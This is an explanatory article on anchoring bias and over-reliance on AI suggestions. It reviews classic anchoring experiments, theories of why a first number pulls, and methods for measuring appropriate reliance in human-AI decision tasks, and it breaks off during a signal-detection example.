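# Anchoring and over-reliance on AI suggestions in writing and decisions

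## What anchoring and over-reliance mean

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgement to be pulled towards a value or text they saw first. Psychologists have studied it for half a century, mostly with numbers. People who see a high figure before estimating something tend to give higher estimates than people who see a low one. Anchoring now matters more in practice because AI assistants show people a phrase, a draft or an answer before they have worked out their own. The AI's version is often good, and people gain by moving towards it. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or worse than what the person would have produced alone.

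Someone replying by email to a colleague who wants comments on a plan might have doubts about the budget. They type "Thanks for sending this", and the mail program suggests a continuation in grey: "it looks great, and I'm excited to see it move forward." They accept it with one key. They can still raise the budget, but the concern now has to follow a sentence of praise, and they reduce it to "one small question about costs". The writer would probably call the email their own, but it may not reflect what they thought of the plan before the grey text appeared.

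*The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (Yocco, 2026) illustrates anchoring in a decision with a hypothetical manager who handles computer failures for a large company. A database goes down, and before the manager has read the diagnostic logs, an AI assistant displays an estimated repair time of two hours. From experience, the manager might have estimated six, but after seeing the AI's figure, they set aside three hours of engineering time. If the repair takes two hours, the AI has saved the company some wasted staffing, but if it takes six, the team is short of people and customers hear about the delay too late.

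### The wheel experiment and the anchoring index

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel numbered 0 to 100 in front of participants. It looked random but was rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

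In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out a way to put a size on such effects. Their anchoring index divides the shift in the median estimates by the gap between the anchors:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. At 0.36, each extra ten points on the wheel went with about 3.6 extra points in the estimate.

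Jacowitz and Kahneman also asked a separate calibration group for estimates without an anchor, and set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. This puts the anchors at comparable positions for every question, whether the answer is in miles or years, so results from different questions can be averaged. Their average index was 0.49.

Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, found a higher one, 0.61, outside the laboratory. They used a mobile game in which players predict things like flight times and share prices. Players who unlocked an extra hint were randomly shown either a low or a high figure, both true. For a flight from Toronto to Paris, one group saw the shortest flight time from a recent ten-day period and the other saw the longest. Their predictions differed accordingly.

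The index measures how far people moved towards the anchor, not whether they should have, so 0.61 doesn't show a worse bias than 0.36. Some movement towards recent flight times is sensible because they are evidence about the next flight, but any movement towards a number from a wheel of fortune is an error because the number is irrelevant.

The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 effect sizes and finds a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. But results vary enormously between studies, and effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, so the wheel, though a vivid demonstration, may be unrepresentative.

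An anchor can also shift people's estimates without changing what they do. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) gave 191 physicians an irrelevant low or high number before they judged how likely it was that a patient had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The average judgement was 23% after the low number and 53% after the high one, but the two groups' treatment choices did not differ. Testing only how an AI assistant shifts estimates could therefore overstate its effect on decisions.

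### Why a first number pulls

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor and move away from it in steps until they reach the first value that seems plausible. Someone who is unsure finds a range of values plausible, so they stop near the top of that range if they started from a high anchor and near the bottom if they started from a low one.

One difficulty for the adjustment explanation is that anchors also work when they are already plausible and people have no reason to adjust away from them. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler cite an experiment in which people valued a house listed at $74,900. Anchors between $65,900 and $83,900, all plausible, still moved the valuations.

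A more recent test also failed to support the theory. If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 898 participants that did not confirm this prediction. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. Estimates after high anchors exceeded those after low anchors by about 1,570 kilometres on average, and a two-minute limit did not significantly widen the gap. The test is weakened somewhat because people under the limit answered much faster but reported feeling no more time pressure than the others.

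Strack and Mussweiler instead explained anchoring as selective recall, which they called selective accessibility. A person asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles might picture the whole north–south extent of the United States. If the anchor is 200 miles, they might picture only Louisiana. Either way, the facts that come to mind fit the anchor, and they are still in mind when the person estimates the river's length.

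To test this, they asked 32 students to compare the height or width of a landmark, such as the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, with a high or low number of metres, and then to estimate its height or width. When both questions concerned the same dimension, the estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.75 standard deviations. When the second question concerned the other dimension, the gap fell to 0.24. If the anchor worked only because people still had the number in mind, the gap should have been about the same in both cases. Thirty-two people in four conditions is a small sample, but Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, found a similar result with 3,299 participants. Their anchors shifted the targeted belief without similarly shifting others, and some of the effect remained several days later.

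Researchers still disagree about selective accessibility. Röseler and colleagues consider it already falsified because earlier studies failed to replicate its predictions. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, also found patterns that fit adjustment, or noise in people's answers, better than selective accessibility. For instance, anchoring was stronger when people had to do a second mental task at the same time.

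A third explanation is that people treat an anchor as a clue, because in conversation they ordinarily assume that a speaker mentions a number for a reason. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, describe how experimenters have tried to rule this out with anchors that nobody could take for information. In one study, people considered a number built from their own telephone number before estimating the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. Anchoring survives some of these precautions, so this inference cannot fully explain it, but it does seem to contribute. In the metastudy, there was less anchoring when the anchor was less informative, and Yasseri and Reher found that a hint labelled as a prediction by a member of the game's staff moved players more than a factual hint of similar size. An AI's answer is displayed because it might be right, which makes it far more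 like the staff member's prediction than like a number from a wheel.

The three explanations suggest different remedies. If people stop adjusting too early, an interface could make them work longer. If the anchor steers what they recall, it would help more to have them collect their own evidence before they see the anchor. If they are inferring something about the source, they need accurate information about how good it is.

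Simply telling people to resist anchoring looks like a weak remedy on any of these accounts. Chapman and Johnson report that most participants in one experiment denied being influenced by the anchor even though they were, and that warnings failed in the two studies that tried them. Newer evidence is slightly more encouraging, as the metastudy found that debiasing instructions or exercises reduced anchoring, although paying people for accuracy did little or nothing.

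### Anchoring and its neighbours

Several other terms describe what happens when people see an AI's output, and writers often use them interchangeably. Anchoring means that the output pulls a person's judgement towards it, whether the result is better or worse.

*Advice taking* means giving weight to someone else's opinion because it may contain information one lacks. Yocco gives the example of a person who would have priced an item at $120, sees an AI's suggestion of $150, and settles on $140. If $150 is the right price, the person was right to listen. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, doubts that such behaviour should be called anchoring.

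*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available evidence, and to miss what the machine misses. Suppose a pharmacist uses software that flags dangerous prescriptions, and it flags nothing. The pharmacist takes the lack of a warning as a reason not to check further, and dispenses the drug without reading the allergy note on the patient's record. Unlike in anchoring, the software gave the pharmacist no number or text to be drawn towards.

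*Over-reliance* is an outcome in which a person accepts AI output that is wrong or worse than their own work would have been. Collins discusses an experiment in which people predicted whether students would pass a class, with an AI prediction beside each case. The experimenters had reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions. A participant over-relied if they went along with a reversed prediction in a case they would otherwise have judged correctly. They may have thought hard and stayed too near the AI's answer, or simply deferred to it, but the final choice looks the same either way.

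*Under-reliance*, the opposite error, is rejecting correct AI output that would have improved the result. Collins reanalysed data from a forecasting experiment in which some participants chose to use a statistical model and could then change ten of its forecasts. On average, their changes made the forecasts less accurate.

Anchoring can accompany either error. Suppose the person in the pricing example moves from $120 to $135 after seeing the AI's suggestion of $150. If the right price is $120, the suggestion has caused a $15 error. If the right price is $150, the suggestion has helped, but the person has given it too little weight. The shift is the same in both cases, so measuring reliance requires a correct answer, or at least a record of what the person would have done alone.

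Writing tasks rarely have a scale or a correct answer. The anchoring index has no direct equivalent for the email about the budget, because there is no scale for measuring "it looks great" and no correct level of enthusiasm to compare it with. The closest substitute is to compare what people write with and without the suggestion, and to ask them separately what they think.

### Forms of help

Assistants differ in how much of the answer they supply and when they supply it. Most of those that researchers have compared take one of six forms.

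| Form of help | What the AI supplies | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestion | A short continuation at the cursor | Accepting, editing or ignoring it, and writing the rest |
| Outline | The main points and their order | Writing the sentences, and changing the plan if it is wrong |
| Draft | A complete text | Editing or approving it |
| Recommendation | An answer or choice in a decision task | Accepting or overruling it |
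| Question | A prompt to think, with no answer attached | Working out the answer |
| Comment on the person's own reasoning | A response to a view or text that the person has already produced | Revising it or standing by it |

The last two are the two forms of reflective assistance, which leaves the answer to the person. In the outage case, a question might be "What did the last failure of this kind involve?" A comment, such as "The logs show a simpler fault," would come after the manager had written down six hours and the reasons for that figure.

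The form of help changes the user's task as well as how much they type. Yocco observes that a price field prefilled with $150 changes the task from finding a price to deciding whether $150 is close enough. Similarly, a writer who is given a draft starts editing before having written anything. An outline lets the writer choose the wording but may determine what the text is about.

Questions can also contain anchors. Tversky and Kahneman presented the number on the wheel to participants in a question, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues shifted beliefs about charitable giving just by asking whether the average household donation was higher or lower than a given sum. An assistant that asks the manager "Will this take more than two hours?" introduces two hours as an anchor, just as it would by recommending that figure.

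A designer has to choose how much of an AI's answer to show, and whether to show it before or after the person has formed a view. Showing more of it sooner saves effort and helps when the AI is right. Holding it back takes more time and means the person misses some good advice, but leaves them better able to notice when the AI is wrong.

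## Deciding when following the AI is a mistake

Someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI has over-relied on it in that case, but following it may still have been sensible. If the AI is usually more accurate than they are, and they can't tell which of its answers are wrong, they will do best by accepting them all. Whether they made a mistake depends on what they knew about the AI's accuracy, so it is hard to judge whether they made one when somebody has misinformed them about it.

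### An AI described as 85% accurate

In the experiment with eight reversed predictions, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (*Deciding Fast and Slow*, 2020) asked 47 online workers to use ten facts about each student, such as past failures, absences and parents' education, to predict whether the student would pass or fail a class. The AI was a simple statistical model that used the same ten facts.

Participants first made predictions for 15 practice cases, seeing the correct answer and the AI's prediction after each one. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match, though its accuracy on the wider set of test cases was only 66.5%. For the main task, the researchers reversed some of the AI's predictions, choosing only correct ones in cases where they expected participants to know enough to disagree. That left the AI right in 21 of 36 cases (58.3%).

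The researchers tested whether more time would make people rely less on the AI, as the insufficient-adjustment theory implies. Each participant had 10 seconds per case in one block of nine cases, and 15, 20 and 25 seconds in the other three blocks, in random order. Participants disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. There were only two possible answers, so disagreeing with a reversed prediction meant being right. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

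The evidence that time helped is weak. Each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, and the confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second. The experiment also had no group working without the AI, so we can't tell how many of the reversed cases people would have got wrong anyway.

A second experiment, with 479 people, made that comparison. This time the AI used only seven facts about each student, while participants saw three more, including weekly study hours. Participants were again told that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right in 60% of the 40 cases in the main task. One group worked alone, and four groups saw the AI's predictions, with different rules for how much time they had.

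| Group | Accuracy on all 40 cases | Accuracy where the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, 25 seconds per case | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| With AI, 18 seconds per case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| With AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| With AI, 25 seconds when its confidence was low and 10 when it was high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, and participants saw whether its confidence was low or high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

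People who saw the AI's prediction were about as accurate overall as people working alone. But when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, they did much worse than people working alone, even when both groups had 25 seconds to decide. Rastogi and colleagues attribute this to anchoring bias.

### Collins's objection

Collins disagrees with this diagnosis. The researchers told participants that the AI was right 85% of the time and showed them practice cases that confirmed it. People who rely on an AI with that record are using the best information they have, and the researchers made that information misleading. To avoid any loss on the cases where the AI was wrong, participants would have had to ignore it completely on those cases, without knowing which they were.

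Collins also noticed that, across the groups, any remedy that made people less likely to accept a wrong prediction also made them less likely to accept a right one, so overall accuracy stayed about the same. He suspects that if the AI really had been 85% accurate, people's mistake would have been following it too little.

A worked example shows how much the stated figure matters. Suppose a question has a yes or no answer, and both are equally likely beforehand. A person gets such questions right 65% of the time, an AI gets them right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to fail on the questions the person fails on. Over 1,000 questions, the AI will be right and the person wrong about 298 times (0.85 × 0.35), and the person will be right and the AI wrong about 98 times (0.15 × 0.65). On the rest they agree. So when they disagree:

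probability that the AI is right = 0.2975 / (0.2975 + 0.0975) ≈ 0.75

The person should switch to the AI's answer. If the AI's true accuracy is 58%, the same calculation gives 0.203 / (0.203 + 0.273), or about 0.43, so the person should keep their own answer.

With only these averages to go on, the rule is to side with whichever of the two is more accurate, even if their errors aren't independent. Per thousand questions, the AI will on average be right in 200 more of the disagreements than the person, because it is 85% accurate and the person is 65% accurate. If the two tend to fail on the same questions, they disagree less often and the AI is right in a larger share of the disagreements.

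Average accuracy is not enough to decide whether to follow the AI when the person knows something about the particular case. If they have good reason to be 90% sure of their answer and an AI that is right 85% of the time disagrees, they should overrule it, because the AI then has only a 39% chance of being right.

On the assumptions above, a person who is right 65% of the time would disagree with an AI that is right 85% of the time on about 14 of 36 cases, and with one that is right 58% of the time on about 17. Few people would notice a difference of three cases, so participants would have had trouble telling from their disagreements with the AI that the 85% figure was false.

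### Testing the two readings

Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring bias precisely enough to test the claim. In their model, an unbiased person combines the odds from their own evidence with the odds from the AI's prediction. A person with anchoring bias first raises the AI's odds to a power, β, that is greater than 1. For the yes/no example, this gives:

odds that the AI is right = (AI's odds)^β / (person's odds)

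An AI that is right 85% of the time has odds of about 5.7 to 1, and a person who is right 65% of the time has odds of about 1.9 to 1. The person would follow this AI with β at 1, which means without any bias. If the AI is right only 58% of the time, its odds are about 1.4 to 1, and the person would follow it only if β were above about 1.9. Following the AI is therefore a sign of bias only in someone who knew its real accuracy, which the researchers didn't tell any group.

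If anything, participants gave the AI less weight than the stated figure justified. Even the worst-performing group overruled more than a third of its wrong, low-confidence predictions. The effect of extra time doesn't settle whether participants were anchored, either. More time might have let them adjust further from an anchor, but it also let them study the student's record for longer, and better evidence of their own would have justified overruling the AI more often.

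The group that saw the AI's confidence is the best candidate for an exception to Collins's trade-off. The AI was wrong in ten of its 20 low-confidence cases, and on those ten this group was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the group with 18 seconds per case. That alone should have made it nearly two points more accurate over all 40 cases, but it was only 0.4 points more accurate, so it apparently lost most of its gain on other cases. These overall differences are not statistically significant, so the trade-off may be avoidable, but the results fit Collins's account better than an explanation based only on bias.

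For someone deploying an assistant, though, a fall from 61.8% to 37.5% is harmful whatever it is called. The obvious remedy here is to correct the accuracy figure by measuring it on cases like the users' own. A figure from a vendor's favourable test set would mislead users much as the practice cases misled these participants.

### Judging the policy and judging the answer

Whether a person has a good policy for when to accept the AI's output is a separate question from whether any one answer was right. The policy is fairly judged by the information the person had when they followed it.

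A person who is right 65% of the time and always follows an AI that is right 85% of the time gets 850 of 1,000 questions right instead of 650, so the policy is a good one. They also accept 150 wrong answers, about 98 of which they would have got right alone. Conversely, someone could follow a poor AI for no good reason and happen to be right.

Researchers don't agree on how to score such a person. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Ten counted accepting any wrong answer as over-reliance, which would give a count of 150. Another ten counted only the cases in which the person's own first answer was right, which would give 98. Either count makes a sensible person look careless unless it is reported alongside the 200 extra right answers.

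An evaluator who calls the policy itself a mistake has to show that a better one was available to that person at the time. For example, the person may have ignored the low confidence the AI displayed, seen it fail repeatedly on similar cases, or had information it lacked. It is reasonable for an employee to trust an official accuracy figure, but the manager may have been unreasonable to publish that figure without checking it on the company's own cases.

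### Overruling a better model

In most experiments where the AI is better at the task than the person, people would have done better by following it more. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone.

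The average hides a split. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people. When the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment that they discuss shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate throughout:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
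| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, participants must have known fairly well which cases to leave to the AI, because always going with whichever was more accurate overall, the human or the AI, would have given only 81%. With the hotel reviews, the AI's help raised participants' accuracy by 14 points, but accepting all of its answers would have raised it by another four. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

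Over-reliance can't explain why a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, because a person who accepts every answer gets the same score as the AI. In a yes/no task, people score lower than the AI only if they reject more of its right answers than its wrong ones. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so this argument applies widely. It supports Collins's view that people usually follow good models too little.

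Forecasting experiments show why designers might let people overrule a better model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) had people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result, though not because of their changes. In this work, which Collins reanalysed, the people who could make ten changes made the forecasts worse, while a group that could adjust forecasts only within a limit did about as well as the untouched algorithm. Letting people make small adjustments can therefore improve results if they would otherwise reject the algorithm altogether.

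Most of these experiments predate today's generative AI, but newer evidence looks similar. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, read and pool experiments only on generative AI. Their October 2026 results cover 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35 standard deviations, though only 171 effect sizes allowed that comparison. The margins of error overlap with those from 2024, so the results don't show that this shortfall has grown.

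The update also found better results when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, so that the person didn't have to approve or overrule a complete answer. That finding is exploratory, and other features of those experiments might explain it. The automated method could also have introduced errors, and the researchers checked for them in samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

### When the AI is nearly always right

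Peer-reviewed experiments lag behind the newest models, and people have fewer good reasons to overrule the most accurate of those models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3.

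The researchers first thought the AI had got several more problems wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and the AI's answer was right in every such case.

In the yes/no example, if the AI is right 98% of the time, even an expert who is right 90% of the time should expect the AI to be right in about 84% of their disagreements. But a user has to know which model they are using, because the other four agents solved 46, 34, 27 and 21 of the same physics problems.

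Stronger models also change the value of human review. Rastogi and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of a person who makes the final decision in a yes/no task. In words:

final accuracy = (AI's accuracy × share of its right answers that the person accepts) + (AI's error rate × share of its wrong answers that the person rejects)

A hypothetical reviewer accepts 95% of an AI's right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. If the AI is 60% accurate, the reviewer raises accuracy to 81%. If the AI is 98% accurate, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to about 94%, because in every 100 cases they catch about one error but reject about five right answers. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 92%, before counting the time that checking takes.

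This sum treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, which they often aren't. With the 98% AI, the reviewer is still worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than about four times the harm of rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for a pharmacist checking for dangerous prescriptions.

High accuracy on hard problems also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with it than with text.

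The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks. They do show that a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to when to follow an AI. A person looking at the mugs might be 99% sure of their count. If they disagree with an AI that is right 97% of the time, the yes/no formula gives the AI about a 0.25 chance of being right. A physicist could sensibly accept an AI's long calculation but overrule its count of the curves on a graph. The test also suggests that one successful trial is weak evidence, since the AI may fail when the user repeats the question or changes it slightly.

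### When there is no correct answer

The calculations so far apply only to tasks with correct answers, and the email about the budget has no correct answer. Researchers can still score prose for quality. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people working with AI on tasks that involved creating something did slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.19 standard deviations, though the difference could be due to chance. But a quality score may not reflect the problem with the email. A reader might rate the version with the warm opening as clearer and more polite than what the writer would have written alone, even though it misrepresents the writer's opinion of the plan.

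Opinions and prose therefore need other standards. One is whether the writer noticed that the suggestion changed what they said. The manager in the outage example can see that the two-hour estimate came from the AI, but the email writer may remember the praise as their own idea. Noticing matters more if a suggestion shifts the writer's opinion as well as their wording, because they can't correct for an influence they're unaware of.

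A writer who sees exactly what the assistant did may still not consent to all of it. They might welcome a friendlier tone but object to having their doubts about the budget softened. People differ in which edits they accept, so an evaluator has to ask those concerned.

A writer can feel that a message is fully theirs even when an assistant steered it. A high score on an ownership questionnaire therefore doesn't show that the text reflects what the writer thought before using the assistant.

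Diversity can only be measured across many writers. One person who accepts the suggestion to open with "it looks great" does no harm to anyone else's writing, but if everyone in the company accepts it, colleagues can no longer tell from an email who actually liked the plan. This is true even if every sender knew about the suggestion and was happy to use it.

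## Measuring reliance in a decision task

Measuring reliance means finding out what the person would have answered without the AI. The manager in the outage example saw a repair time of two hours on the screen and set aside three hours of engineering time. An observer can't tell from those two numbers alone whether the AI had any effect, because the manager might have planned on six hours before seeing the screen, or might have had three in mind all along.

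### The two-answer procedure

The usual way to find out is to ask. The participant answers, sees the AI's advice and then answers again, a procedure that psychologists first used to study how people take advice from each other. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. A full study has five parts:

1. Each participant answers the case alone and rates their confidence.
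2. The AI output appears, in the form that users of the real product will see.
3. The participant gives a final answer and rates their confidence again.
4. The AI is wrong in some of the cases, and the researcher knows which.
5. A separate group, chosen at random, works on the same cases without the AI.

Some researchers check that participants have read the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to identify the features highlighted in the AI's explanation before they could continue. The check screens out inattentive people, but it probably also makes participants read more carefully than ordinary users would.

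A decision task that measures reliance needs to include cases where the AI is wrong. If the AI is always right, someone who accepts every suggestion gets a perfect score, and that score doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

Including a group without AI helps researchers avoid two errors. First, people sometimes correct themselves on a second look, so this group should also answer twice. Otherwise, the researcher will credit the AI with those corrections. Second, participants who know they will get AI help may take less care over their first answer, which makes the AI look more useful than it is. If so, their first answers will be worse than those of the group without AI.

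Data from real workplaces often record only final answers, so they show how often people ended up agreeing with the AI, but not why. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists after their employer introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolisms. At first they disagreed with nearly 30% of the embolisms it detected in emergency patients, and by the second year with about 13%. The disagreement rate could have fallen because they learned that the AI was usually right, became better at seeing small clots themselves, or stopped checking.

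### How asking first changes the result

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's affects the final answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's judgements together with the image. The other recorded provisional diagnoses, then saw the AI's judgements and could revise. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The second group changed only about 5% of the provisional diagnoses that differed from the AI's.

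Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion made the radiologists less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where the correct answer was most certain, those who answered first were right 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96% for those who saw the AI at once. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 66% and 62%. These differences are uncertain because there were only 19 people.

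Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, acknowledge this weakness in their own two-answer experiment and suggest that a person's first answer may become an anchor. The procedure therefore tends to underestimate how far people follow an AI that answers before they do. If the product shows the AI's answer first, a study needs three groups: one without AI, one that sees the AI's answer at once, and one that answers before seeing it. Comparing the first two groups measures the product's effect on accuracy, and the third shows how people respond when they and the AI disagree.

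Fogliato and colleagues also estimated the AI's influence without using first answers. The AI gave every finding a confidence score but added a red flag only if the score was at least 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should be about equally likely to be real, so a jump in how often radiologists report them suggests that the flag influenced them. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it.

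But the share also rose from 25% to 40% among those who answered first, and they rarely revised their answers. Most of that 15-point rise probably came from differences between the findings, which leaves about 13 points attributable to the flag. A company could look for a similar jump in its own records, but without a comparison group it would overestimate the flag's effect.

### Weight of advice

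For numerical answers, the standard measure is *weight of advice*. It gives the distance a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a manager estimates six hours, sees the AI's estimate of two and settles on three, the weight given to the AI's advice is (3 − 6) / (2 − 6) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. On a yes/no question, someone who disagrees with the AI can only keep their answer or switch to the AI's, so their average weight is the share of disagreements in which they switched.

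The best weight depends on how accurate the AI is. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, uses a benchmark from research on advice, which is to move about halfway, and reports a larger shift than that. Halfway is best if the person and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are independent. If they aren't equally accurate, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the formula is:

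best weight = (person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

When the person's typical error is twice the AI's, this gives a weight of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 on the AI's advice. Someone who moves 60% of the way towards that AI's suggestion exceeds the benchmark but still gives the advice too little weight.

The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and small revisions can produce extreme values when the two are close. A manager who raises an estimate from 2.1 hours to 2.3 after seeing the AI's estimate of 2 hours gets a weight of −2. Researchers should decide how to treat such cases before they collect data. They should also look at more than the average, since an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway or that half the participants copied the AI while the rest ignored it.

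Comparisons between groups need care too. As *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes, people often discount advice more heavily the further it is from their own judgement. Two groups using the same interface can therefore give different weight to its advice just because their first answers differed.

### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Weight of advice doesn't measure whether people changed their answers in the right cases. For questions with a correct answer, Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their own answer when they began right and the AI was wrong.

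Suppose someone works through 200 yes/no cases:

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 40/50 = 0.80, and relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40. Accuracy comes out as follows:

- The person alone gets 130 of 200 right, or 65%.
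- The AI alone gets 160 right, or 80%.
- The person with the AI gets 158 right, or 79%.
- Perfect choice between the two answers would get 180 right, or 90%.

This person both over-relies and under-relies on the AI. They gave up a right answer in 12 cases and rejected the AI's right answer in 10. Advising them to trust the AI less might reduce the first kind of error, but it would probably increase the second.

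Without the first answers, a researcher would see only that the person ended up agreeing with 32 of the AI's 40 wrong answers. In 20 of those 32 cases, the person had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude all cases where the first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The AI may still make people more confident in a shared mistake in those cases, which is one reason to record confidence.

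The person gets two fewer cases right than the AI alone because they keep eight correct answers of their own but reject ten of the AI's.

In practice, people often rely on AI too little. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

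At those rates, the person in the example would keep 16 right answers when the AI was wrong, instead of eight. But they would accept only 17 of the AI's 50 corrections, and their accuracy would fall from 79% to 71.5%. A designer who measured only over-reliance would count this as an improvement.

People are unlikely to reach 1 on both rates, because they would have to recognise every AI mistake that they had not made themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance for failing to separate how often people follow the AI from how well they can tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. In the 200 cases, for example, accepting every answer would raise accuracy by only one point, to 80%. Reaching 90% would require the person to get better at telling when the AI is wrong.

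### Sensitivity and the evidence threshold

Signal detection theory separately measures how well people tell two kinds of case apart and how much evidence they need before choosing one. Suppose an insurance company asks staff to pick out the fraudulent claims in a batch of suspicious ones. Fraudulent claims arouse more suspicion on average, but the levels overlap because some honest claims look odd and some fraudulent ones look ordinary. A staff member labels a claim fraudulent when their suspicion passes a certain level, which is their evidence threshold.

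The *hit rate*, H, is the share of fraudulent claims that the reader calls fraud. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of honest claims that they call fraud. Two formulas turn these into a measure of sensitivity, d′, and a measure of the threshold, c:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average suspicion that frauds arouse and the average that honest claims arouse, so a d′ of 0 means the reader can't tell them apart. When c is 0, the threshold for saying "fraud" is midway between the two averages. The reader demands more evidence when c is positive and less when it is negative.

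Suppose readers without AI have a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Z(0.60) is 0.253 and Z(0.05) is −1.645, which gives a d′ of 1.90 and a c of 0.70. With AI recommendations, the rates are 0.75 and 0.12. If 140 of the 440 claims in the batch are fraudulent, the results look like this:

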